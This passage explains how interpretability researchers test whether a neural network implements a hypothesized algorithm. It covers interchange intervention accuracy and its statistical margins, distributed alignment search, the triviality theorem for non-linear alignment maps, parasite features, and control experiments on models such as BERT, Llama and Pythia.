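Asiaee defines the quantity that the score estimates as an average over two declared probability distributions, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of trials n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the true average lies within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the observed one. That margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 trials, and narrowing it to one point takes about 18,400 trials.

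This guarantee does not hold if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, since a fluctuating score will sometimes look good by luck. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a new interval after each trial. There is a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points, which makes the intervals wider. After 5,000 trials the margin is 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 for a sample size fixed in advance.

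A second version of the interval is narrower when the scores vary little, as they do when nearly every swap succeeds. For each candidate value of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that value, at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. A gambler facing fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the gambler reaches $20, the method rules that value out, and the remaining values form the interval.

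Asiaee tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The high-level models were reduced versions of the network rather than readable algorithms, and each kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. In each trial, every retained unit had a fixed probability of taking its value from another image. The best 256-unit version agreed with the full network in 99.0% of trials when that probability was 10%, but in only 68.9% when it was 50%. At the 10% setting, the betting method needed 64 trials to certify at least 90% agreement, and the simpler method needed 1,141. At the 50% setting, none of the twelve reduced versions that Asiaee reports came close to 90% agreement.

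A change in the testing procedure thus moved the score by 30 points, far more than any sampling error in these experiments. The score also depended on how outputs were compared. In one test with a 50% swap probability, it was 67.4% when based on matching answers and 57.8% when based on the underlying probabilities. The experiment detected no such difference at swap probabilities of 20% or less.

Margins of error also show which comparisons the data support. Two ways of reducing the network differed by 3.3 points. The margin of error on that difference was 6.7 points under the simpler method and 1.6 under the betting method, so only the betting method establishes a difference. A researcher who tests many alignments and reports the best one needs a further correction, because the best of many scores is partly luck. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed risk of error by the number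 of alignments tested. For the 36 locations in BERT, a total risk of 5% would allow about 0.14% for each.

The method can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, giving those trials less weight so that the average still refers to the declared distribution. This helps find failures, but certifying a high score can then take more trials. In one case it took 131 instead of 64.

None of this shows that a high-level model is correct. Asiaee separates estimating a score from determining whether it captures the causal structure of interest, and addresses only estimation. For the two-neuron network, a certificate that IIA is at least 90% would be accurate with the first variable aligned to h1, even though that alignment is wrong.

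### Activation patching and causal scrubbing

"Activation patching" and "interchange intervention" often mean the same operation, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating the terms as synonyms, although some researchers also use the first for replacing activations with zeros or averages. In a typical patching experiment, the researcher runs the network on a normal prompt and a corrupted one, copies some activations from the normal run into the corrupted run, and measures how much of the normal behavior returns, without using a high-level model to predict the output.

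Asiaee applied the same statistics to an experiment of this kind on GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Restoring groups of 3 to 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words, recovered 96% to 97% of the model's preference for the right name. This is good evidence that those heads matter for the task, but it doesn't show which variable they carry, because the experiment didn't test a hypothesis about a variable.

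Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses a high-level model only to choose the swaps. Activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get values from random inputs. Activations aligned with a variable also get values from random inputs, but only from those where the variable has the same value as on the base input. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements should not reduce performance, so the score is the share of the network's original performance that remains.

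In the two-neuron network with one variable aligned to each neuron, only the base (1, 1) can give a wrong answer. For that base, the value of h1 may come from (1, 0) or (1, 1), and the value of h2 from (0, 1) or (1, 1). One of the four combinations, again 0.60 and 0.94, gives the wrong answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the network keeps 15/16 of its performance, the same figure as its IIA.

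The two tests can disagree in other cases. An interchange intervention leaves everything outside the aligned activations as it was on the base input, so it can succeed even if the network also relies on parts the hypothesis omits. Causal scrubbing randomizes those parts and so detects the omission. But it never changes the value of a high-level variable, so it doesn't test whether changing it would change the output as the high-level model predicts.

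## Searching for the alignment with gradient descent

An interchange intervention tests one alignment at a time, so researchers studying a large network also need a way to find a good alignment.

Trying every alignment takes too long. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, and in 2023 Geiger and colleagues needed about a second to test each one. Testing them all would have taken 19 years and would still have covered only whole neurons. They instead introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments also used to train neural networks. DAS took about eight minutes on the same problem.

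### How the search works

DAS needs a trained network, a high-level model with an intermediate variable V, and many pairs of inputs. It works as follows:

1. Fix the network's weights and the high-level model. Neither changes during the search.
2. Choose a site, such as one layer of the network, and the number of dimensions k that V may occupy there.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations at the site. Each run gives a list of d numbers.
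4. Multiply both lists by R, an orthogonal matrix, to get d new coordinates. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects points without stretching anything.
5. Replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source.
6. Multiply by the inverse of R to get back to ordinary activations, and let the base run finish.
7. Compare the output with the one the high-level model predicts, and adjust R so that the predicted output becomes more probable.

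Steps 3 to 7 repeat for many pairs. Let P(y | b, s, R) be the probability that the network gives to output y on base b after the swap from source s. As before, H(b, V←s) is the high-level model's output after the matching swap. DAS looks for the R that minimizes

Loss(R) = −Σ log P(H(b, V←s) | b, s, R)

where the sum runs over the training pairs. This is the cross-entropy loss. It is 0 if the network always gives the predicted output a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. To align several variables at once, researchers give each one its own block of coordinates and its own source.

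The two-neuron AND network shows why the search uses this loss rather than IIA. Here d is 2 and k is 1, so choosing R means choosing an angle. For the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the output should be true, which requires h1 + h2 to exceed 1.8. Swapping h1 itself, at an angle of 0 degrees, gives 1.54, while 10 degrees gives 1.74 and the correct angle of 20 degrees gives 1.88. At 10 degrees the output is still false, so IIA does not improve, but the loss falls because the sum is closer to the threshold. Other pairs keep the angle from growing too large. For the base (1, 1) and the source (1, 0), the output should stay true, but at 30 degrees the sum drops to 1.64.

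The training target for each pair is the hypothesized high-level model's output after the swap, whether or not the network works that way. For the network that adds three numbers, testing for X+Y therefore means training R on different targets than testing for Y+Z. Because the targets come from the hypothesis, DAS looks for the subspace that most favors it. Support for the hypothesis depends on how well that subspace predicts the results of new swaps, and on whether rival hypotheses do worse after the same search.

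The researcher still has to choose the site and k, usually by trying several options. The search can also get stuck, so researchers typically run it from several random starting points and report the best result. Recent studies often store only the k directions they need instead of the whole matrix. For a site with 4,096 activations and k = 8, this reduces the number of learned values from 16.8 million to about 33,000. If W is a matrix with those directions as its columns, the new activations are h_b + W Wᵀ(h_s − h_b), where h_b and h_s are the base and source activations. A single direction can be enough, as in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which uses k = 1 throughout.

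### Judging whether two pairs match

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the equality task, in which the answer is yes if both pairs of objects match or neither does. They trained networks with three hidden layers to perfect accuracy, even on objects not seen in training. They then compared three high-level models that all solve the task perfectly. One computes whether each pair matches, one computes this only for the first pair, and one stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the final step.

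This table gives the best IIA in the first hidden layer, where chance is about 0.50. "Adjacent neurons" means a search through groups of neighboring neurons, and "nearest neurons" means the whole neurons closest to the directions that DAS learned.

| Intermediate variables | DAS | Adjacent neurons | Nearest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
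| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

With the same search procedure, DAS found the two equality relations but not the first object's identity. By the third layer, all three hypotheses scored close to chance, as we would expect if the network had already combined the relations into an answer.

### An entailment variable that was really two words

The second experiment again used BERT and pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The hypothesized algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain "not". In 2020, swaps of whole activations had supported a similar algorithm only on small groups of examples. With DAS, Geiger and colleagues gave each variable 256 of the 768 dimensions at one position in layer 9 of BERT's 12 and reached an IIA of 100%, compared with about 50% for whole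 neurons.

A perfect score could have either of two explanations. BERT may have worked out the relation between the words by layer 9 and stored it in the subspace, or the subspace may hold the two words themselves. In the second case, a swap would carry both words over from the source, and later layers would work out how they are related, producing the same output.

To find out, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one that acted only on the coordinates already assigned to the entailment variable. They looked for half of those coordinates that carried the identity of one word, using labels from a different high-level model in which the variable is that word.

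Suppose the base has the words "animal" and "organism", and the source has "poodle" and "dog". In both cases, the first word entails the second. If the subspace stores only whether the entailment holds, it stores a yes in both runs, so swapping part of it should not change the answer. If it stores the words, the experimenter can move just the second one from the source into the base. This creates the pair "animal" and "dog", and the answer should change, because not every animal is a dog.

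In BERT, the second search reached an IIA of 97% to 98%, which indicates that the apparent entailment variable was almost entirely a pair of word identities. The same test scored 50% to 51% on the equality network, so the search could not recover the first object from the subspace for "the first pair matches". That network seems to have computed the relation and discarded the objects. The negative result is weaker evidence than the positive one, since the objects might still be encoded in a form this kind of search can't find.

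The 100% score for BERT was formally correct. A value map can merge values, so it can assign every pair of words to the relation between them, and the high-level model is then an abstraction of the network. But this doesn't show that BERT has already computed the relation at that point. The same thing can happen in any network. In the adding network, for example, swapping the inputs X and Y together always has the same effect as swapping X+Y, even if the network never computes that sum. To show that a network has computed a variable at some site, we therefore also need to check whether the values that the variable is computed from can still be swapped separately there.

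### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

Choosing k by trial and error takes a lot of compute in large models. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS that learns k. It gives each coordinate i a weight between 0 and 1, so a coordinate can be partly swapped. For a single variable, the weight is roughly sigmoid((c − i)/β), where c is a learned boundary and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Coordinates well below the boundary take nearly all of their value from the source, and those well above it keep nearly all of their base value. During training, β shrinks toward 0, which makes the boundary sharper. The final test uses weights of exactly 0 or 1.

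Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. They told it to say yes only if a price fell between two given amounts, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| What the high-level model computes first | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
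| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself, as a pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The gap is larger than the raw scores suggest, because the last two models have a higher baseline. The first model is a simplified version of the second that leaves the upper limit to the final step, so it has fewer ways to fail and the two are not really rivals. IIA can exceed Alpaca's 85% accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the network in a state from which it answers correctly.

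The alignments also still worked when the task changed. Wu and colleagues learned one for the lower-limit variable using only the range $5.49 to $8.49, then tested it on $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. When the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, the alignment for both limits still scored 83%. It scored the same when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", a test that a subspace that only pushed the model toward the word "Yes" would have failed. Where the method found a variable, it needed only 5% to 10% of the dimensions.

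### How DAS compares with other methods

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares DAS with four other ways of finding the activations that carry a variable. The simplest swaps all the activations at a site. The other three each learn which coordinates to swap from a fixed set: neurons, principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many components, few of which are active at once.

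In one multiple-choice task, the network reads that a box is brown and has to pick the letter next to "brown" from a list. The high-level model finds the position of the right choice and then looks up the letter there. Some test pairs change both the positions and the letters, so that swapping the position should give a different answer from swapping the letter. Another task is addition, where the high-level model has a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 17+25 and the source is 30+47, the swap removes the carry, and the network should answer 32 instead of 42.

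These are the IIA percentages for the language model Llama-3.1 8B, at the best layer for each method:

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | All activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice | 91 | 73 | 74 | 65 | 68 |
| Continent of a city | 83 | 80 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Country of a city | 64 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| Carrying the one | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |

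Mueller and colleagues aren't surprised that DAS succeeded, since it constructs directions to fit the high-level model, while the other methods can only choose among existing ones. Autoencoder features, which many researchers had hoped would correspond to meaningful concepts, did no better than neurons.

DAS didn't always score highest. For the carry variable in a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, its best score was 35%, compared with 43% for neurons, though Mueller and colleagues regard all the Gemma results as no better than chance. They suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

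*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used the same benchmark. Two versions of DAS with non-linear functions scored 78% and 79% on the variable for a city's country in Llama, where the previous best was 64%. Only one of them was tested on the carry variable, and it scored 65%, the same as ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves rather than find it in the model.

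### Finding the site

DAS searches within one site, so researchers often have to repeat it at every layer. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) narrow down the sites first. They swap a high-level variable on many pairs of inputs and record how the predicted output changes. They then swap the activations at each candidate site on the same pairs and record how the network's output changes. In the adding network, a unit that holds X+Y would produce the same pattern of changes as the variable X+Y, and a unit that holds Z would produce a different one.

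PLOT matches the patterns using optimal transport, a mathematical method for rearranging one distribution into another while moving weight the shortest total distance. Here, a variable and a site are close if their patterns are similar. This produces a table of weights linking every variable to every site. Researchers can use the table to build a swap directly, without learning a rotation, or to choose a site for DAS.

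Using PLOT to choose the site saved a lot of time in the larger experiments. On the multiple-choice task with Gemma-2 2B, running DAS at all 26 layers took 510 minutes and reached an average IIA of 89.6%. Choosing the layer with PLOT and then running DAS took 25 minutes and reached 87.5%. Most of the drop came from the position variable, whose IIA fell from 92.2% to 88.1%. In a small network that adds four-digit binary numbers, both approaches reached 99.1%, in 15 seconds with PLOT and 55 seconds without it.

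On the equality task, Chang and colleagues used PLOT alone and swapped only whole neurons. The average IIA was 99.3% and the search took 4 seconds, compared with 99.7% and 184 seconds for DAS. When they scored pairs on which the variable changes separately from pairs on which it stays the same, PLOT exceeded 99% on both kinds for both variables. These results qualify the 2023 finding that whole neurons did badly on this task. The earlier search tried only neighboring neurons, so part of its failure may have been due to the search rather than the network. But the networks were different, and PLOT can change a neuron by more or less than the full difference between the two runs, which an ordinary swap can't do.

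### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* uses DAS to follow a computation through Llama-3.1 8B, which can usually answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The study looked for three variables at the last position in the prompt: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. It ran a separate search after each step of processing, with subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months.

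Just before one component of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the number to add succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while the score for the resulting month rose to 100%. This shows that the inputs can no longer be reliably swapped separately at the point where the result appears, which is the kind of evidence that was missing for BERT.

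These scores are consistent with two algorithms. To find the month six months after August, Llama might count around a circle of twelve months, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Swaps between different tasks distinguished the two. Copying the result subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem tended to make Llama answer 14. Prompts whose answer is March produced different numbers depending on whether the sum was 3 or 15, which should not happen if Llama had stored only the month. The swap gave the predicted sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, and it never made Llama answer with a month. In the other direction, copying the subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February.

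Llama seems to add by placing numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, for example, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point. It seems to use the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. This method of adding may be one reason Mueller and colleagues found so little sign of a carry variable in the same model.

### Training the network to fit the hypothesis

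Interchange intervention training, the technique that repaired the small AND network with a single update, fixes the alignment and trains the network's weights, the reverse of DAS. The loss has the same form as in DAS, and its gradient passes through both the base run and the source run, so weights that come before the swapped activations receive an adjustment from each. Geiger and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero for all pairs, the high-level model with that one intermediate variable is an abstraction of the network. The model can also be an abstraction when the loss is above zero, because the network can give the right output after every swap without assigning it a probability of 1.

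Geiger and colleagues tested the technique on pictures of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A digit from 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training set left out certain digits in each of those three positions, and the test set included them. They assigned each quarter of an early layer to the digit in the matching quarter of the picture and trained the network to respond correctly to swaps.

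| Training method | Test accuracy | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra pictures made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between different positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows that the improvement depended on moving activations from one position to another, which trained the network on the missing combinations. Extra pictures provided much the same training and helped nearly as much, so the internal swaps added little on this task.

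A second experiment showed more clearly that a network can answer correctly without following the hypothesized algorithm. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge the relation between two sentences. Their high-level model first compares the sentences' verb phrases. Extra training examples made BERT's answers perfect but left its IIA very low, while interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. A high IIA after this kind of training is evidence about the network that the training produced, not about how an ordinarily trained BERT does the task.

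## How much freedom the alignment map may have

DAS searches only among rotations, but the definition of abstraction-under-translation allows any invertible alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with any such map allowed and under five assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, so a perfect score would not show which algorithm the network uses.

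### The theorem

The five assumptions are:

1. It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, and for each possible output, some activations would make the network give that output.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron in each layer left over.
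5. The network answers every input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 when its weights are random, ignoring rounding. This holds even though ReLU can erase differences between inputs. They also compared the activations of a small trained network on 1.28 million inputs and found no two alike. The third assumption can fail in language models, because some words may never be the model's top choice, whatever the activations, but this seems rare in practice.

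The proof builds an alignment map in which every new coordinate identifies the whole input. A single coordinate can do this because there are more than enough real numbers to give each input its own. For example, a layer of the network that adds three numbers might have two coordinates, one assigned to X+Y and one left over. On the input (1, 3, 5) both coordinates would be 135, and on (4, 5, 6) both would be 456. Either coordinate is enough to work out X+Y.

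We now swap the coordinate for X+Y from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 3, 5). The coordinates become 456 and 135, a combination that no input produces. Nothing so far determines which activations this combination stands for, so we can choose some that make the network output 14, as the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis were that the network adds Y and Z first, we would choose activations that make it output 12.

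We can do the same for every pair of different inputs. Infinitely many activations lead to each output, so we can always pick an unused one, which keeps the map invertible. The only case where we can't choose is when the base and source are the same, because a real input does produce the combination 135 and 135. The network's output must then be correct, which is why the proof needs the fifth assumption. The full proof works through the layers in order and also covers swaps of several variables from different sources.

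In this construction, the map supplies the result of each swap, and the network only has to carry it out. The map also does not usefully locate X+Y, since every coordinate contains the entire input. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between two models under interventions does not necessarily show where the detailed model represents each high-level variable.

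Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new inputs.

### What learned maps can do

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map in experiments. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are and only chooses which ones to swap. The next is a rotation, as in DAS. The most flexible is a reversible network, a neural network whose layers can each be undone exactly. Adding layers or widening them makes it more flexible.

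The networks trained on the equality task had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. With rotations, the IIA for the two equality relations fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With reversible networks, it was close to perfect in every layer. The drop therefore appears only if we assume that the map is a rotation, although it had seemed to show that the network combines the two relations into an answer by the third layer.

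The most flexible map also reached an IIA of over 80% for the two relations in untrained networks with random weights, compared with about 50% by chance. Simpler maps reached higher scores as training progressed.

The results were more extreme for Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies at many stages of training. The task was to identify who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should prefer "Juana" as the next word. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named.

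Sutter and colleagues tested models of four sizes, and only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned this task. When they used reversible networks as alignment maps, the IIA was 100% for untrained models of all four sizes. They could also align the algorithm with the fully trained models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task, though less accurately than before training. A model can fail the task and still have a high IIA because nearly all test pairs combine two different inputs, and for those the map can supply the answer.

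The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer reversible network had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. Their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy but was sometimes higher.

The IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object in the equality task. Geiger and colleagues write of these experiments that the maps were strikingly difficult to find and that even reversible networks with several layers could not learn them. This is true of that hypothesis, but not of the two equality relations or the Pythia experiments.

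The first object was hard to find even though the activations still contained it. Training had moved inputs closer together if they shared two equality relations. In the third layer, the smallest distance between such inputs was about 1/45 of that between inputs with different relations. In the raw inputs, the ratio was only about 1/2. When Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible network on 1.28 million swaps, it never scored above 55% even on those swaps. When they trained it on 1,000, it scored over 99% on them. The reversible network could memorize a thousand cases but could not learn the far more complicated map that the theorem describes.

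Flexible maps therefore don't confirm every hypothesis in practice. But a failed search is weak evidence that no map exists. In one run on an untrained Pythia model, the loss hardly changed between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly dropped. A researcher who stopped at step 5,000 could easily have concluded that the algorithm did not fit.

### Does a rock run every program?

The theorem revives the objection of Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) that physical states are too easy to map to computational states. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states. Suppose an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to rules, goes from state A to state B and back to A. If we label the rock's successive states A, B and A, each change in the rock matches a step of the automaton.

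These labels cover only what the rock actually did, not what it would have done if the automaton had started in another state. Chalmers's stricter account (1996) therefore requires the right transitions even from states the system never enters. It also requires a separate part of the system for each component of the computation's state.

Interchange interventions give each variable its own part of the activations and test combinations that no input produces. This seems to meet both demands, but the theorem shows that it is not enough if a "part" can be a coordinate of any map. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's.

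The theorem applies only to systems that keep all the information in their inputs and already give the right answers, so it doesn't apply to rocks. It therefore doesn't make it trivial to claim that a network solves a task. It does make it trivial to claim that the network uses one algorithm for the task rather than another, which is what interpretability researchers want to find out.

### Allowing only linear maps

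The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The proof doesn't work for these, because a linear map must apply the same rule to all activations and can't set the result of each swap separately. There is also reason to expect networks to store information linearly, since each layer typically starts by computing weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and can easily use information stored that way.

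Researchers have used linear maps to find variables in tasks ranging from arithmetic to grammar. But as Geiger and colleagues point out, this work assumes that the relevant variables are linear. It shows that many are, but linear maps would miss any nonlinear ones.

Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and these networks are the clearest counterexample to the idea that each variable occupies its own linear subspace. The networks represent a symbol by the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence by the vector's length. If the same symbol appears twice, both occurrences lie along one line, so no linear subspace contains only one of them.

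Geiger and colleagues know of no variable that a pretrained large language model uses in non-linear form, while Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear. They disagree partly about what "non-linear" means. Both groups cite the finding by Engels and colleagues (2025) that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as non-linear, whereas Geiger and colleagues count it as a linear feature with more than one dimension. DAS can handle circles because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains one, and it also found the months in Llama.

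The better scores for non-linear maps in the BlackboxNLP competition can't settle the question, because such maps may learn a variable themselves.

One experiment checked the maps against a known answer. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two does as well. Algorithm 1 checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, and then answers yes if either is true. Algorithm 2 checks whether the first or third pair matches, and separately whether the second does, and answers yes if both are true. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to give one network Algorithm 1 and another Algorithm 2. The approximate IIA from the second layer on was:

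| Algorithm in the network | Algorithm tested | Rotation | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | Almost 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right algorithm both times, and reversible networks could not. But the training had assigned each variable its own group of neurons, so the correct alignment was linear by design. When a network develops an algorithm by itself, the correct alignment might not be linear.

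### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions only partly solves the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, proved that an invertible linear map can make a network appear to use a variable that it does not use. The map combines two directions in the activations that the network itself need not connect. One clearly separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't, and moving the activations along the other changes the output.

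Suppose one coordinate records the gender of a sentence's subject, with −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A second coordinate determines the verb, which is singular if the coordinate is negative and plural if it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so the second coordinate is always −0.5. The verb does not depend on gender in English or in the model.

With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the runs differ by 2 in the gender coordinate and by 0 in the verb coordinate. Swapping along the diagonal between the two coordinates changes both by 1, which moves the base from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5) and makes its verb plural. It looks as if the model had a variable that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

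A rotation is enough in this example. When the resulting change in the activations is too small to affect the output, a general linear map can enlarge it by stretching some directions, which a rotation can't do. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for rotations, but under stricter conditions.

They then searched for such variables in real models, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotate the activations and then apply an invertible linear function to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1b, the maps produced the nonsensical link between gender and verbs much more strongly than rotations did. In Llama-3.1 8B, they also gave good results for the carry variable in two-digit addition, for which the best DAS score in the MIB benchmark was only 65%.

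This "carry" variable was probably not the one Llama uses, if it uses one at all. Removing the two dimensions the map had found reduced Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The small drop isn't conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing component. But Sutter and colleagues could also use the same signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, whereas a real carry should change it only by 10.

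### Testing the map on new inputs

Another way to rule out contrived maps is to require that they work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the test on the 410-million-parameter model with entirely different names and found a difference between the trained and untrained models that the original test had missed. Even reversible networks failed on the untrained model, but on the trained model they still scored perfectly, and rotations did reasonably well.

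Testing on new inputs does not always show whether the network implements the hypothesized model. In the equality task, each object is a random list of numbers, so the test swaps already involved objects that were not used to train the map. The untrained network still scored over 80%. Whether two objects match is a fairly simple rule, and a reversible network used as the map can learn it. Success on new inputs may therefore mean that the map has learned the rule, rather than the network being tested.

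A stricter test is to apply a trained map, unchanged, to a different type of input. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, partly in response to the triviality theorem. They gave language models descriptions in which a cup, for example, is blue in reality and green in a painting, and used DAS to find a subspace that controls which color the model reports. Other descriptions replaced the painting with a belief, an earlier time or a hypothetical situation.

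In Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, subspaces trained on one type of description changed the answer as intended in 81% to 85% of swaps on the other types. Random subspaces of the same size did so in 28% to 38%. A subspace trained on statements about the past also worked for statements about the future, with success rates of 81% to 90% across three model families.

Steele and colleagues had decided in advance that transfer had to reach 0.7 to count as a shared mechanism, on a scale where 0 is the success rate of a random subspace and 1 is the rate on the type used for training. The three models averaged 0.71, 0.73 and 0.89, although some individual runs on two of them fell below 0.7. These results are hard to explain by a map that only fits one set of examples. They don't completely rule out a map that joins two unrelated directions, because both directions might also be present in the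 new descriptions.

Geiger and colleagues also want an alignment to help predict what a network will do on untested inputs. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate variables in language models. Checking these variables helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, including ones that could mislead other prediction methods. For instance, if the task is to judge whether a price falls within a range, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira. Models tended to succeed when they processed the new input with an algorithm they already used. A map that only lists the result of each swap would not help with such predictions.

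### Controls

A high IIA means little until we know how much of it comes from the map. One control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. That network has not learned the task, so a high score shows that the search can produce the predicted outputs without any learned algorithm. Linear maps raise this concern too. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier studies using them sometimes found above-chance scores in random networks.

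Another control is to swap a random subspace in the trained network. Steele and colleagues found that in Qwen, swapping a single random direction produced the intended color 58% of the time. Using the difference between the average activations in the two situations as the direction did no better. In the same run, DAS reached 88% with one direction, 97% with two and 100% with four, but only the improvement over 58% is evidence for the learned subspace.

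Testing many random directions is important. Steele and colleagues ran a related experiment in which they added a direction to the activations instead of swapping along it. Three random directions changed the answer at rates between 2% and 57%. Almost any chosen direction would look effective compared with the lowest of these. Their hand-built direction changed the answer 48% of the time, which was within the range of 20 random ones.

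Comparisons with a random subspace or an untrained network do not reliably detect a parasite feature like the link between gender and verbs. The feature can easily score higher than a random subspace because its directions were optimized to produce the desired result. An untrained network may not contain the feature because it has not yet learned a direction that controls verbs. A better check is to search the trained network for a variable that it almost certainly does not use. If that search succeeds, success on the real hypothesis is much weaker evidence.

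Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a similar control for probes. They trained each probe on arbitrary labels as well as real ones and measured how much better it did on the real ones. Arora and colleagues (2024) later applied the idea to interventions. The experiment with gender and verbs amounts to a control of this type, and shows that even nearly rotational maps can fail one.

### Accounting for the map's complexity

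We could judge a map by its complexity as well as its score. Researchers tried this with probes, for example by plotting accuracy against complexity or by measuring how concisely a probe lets one describe the labels. Sutter and colleagues say that those researchers never agreed on a solution and that alignment maps now raise the same problem.

In the Pythia experiments, trained and untrained models differed in how complex the alignment map had to be. Early in training, only the deepest reversible network gave a consistently near-perfect IIA. By the end, one or two layers were enough. Reporting the simplest map that works would therefore be more informative than reporting only the best score. But the number of layers is a crude measure of complexity, since it depends on the type of map and on how well the search went.

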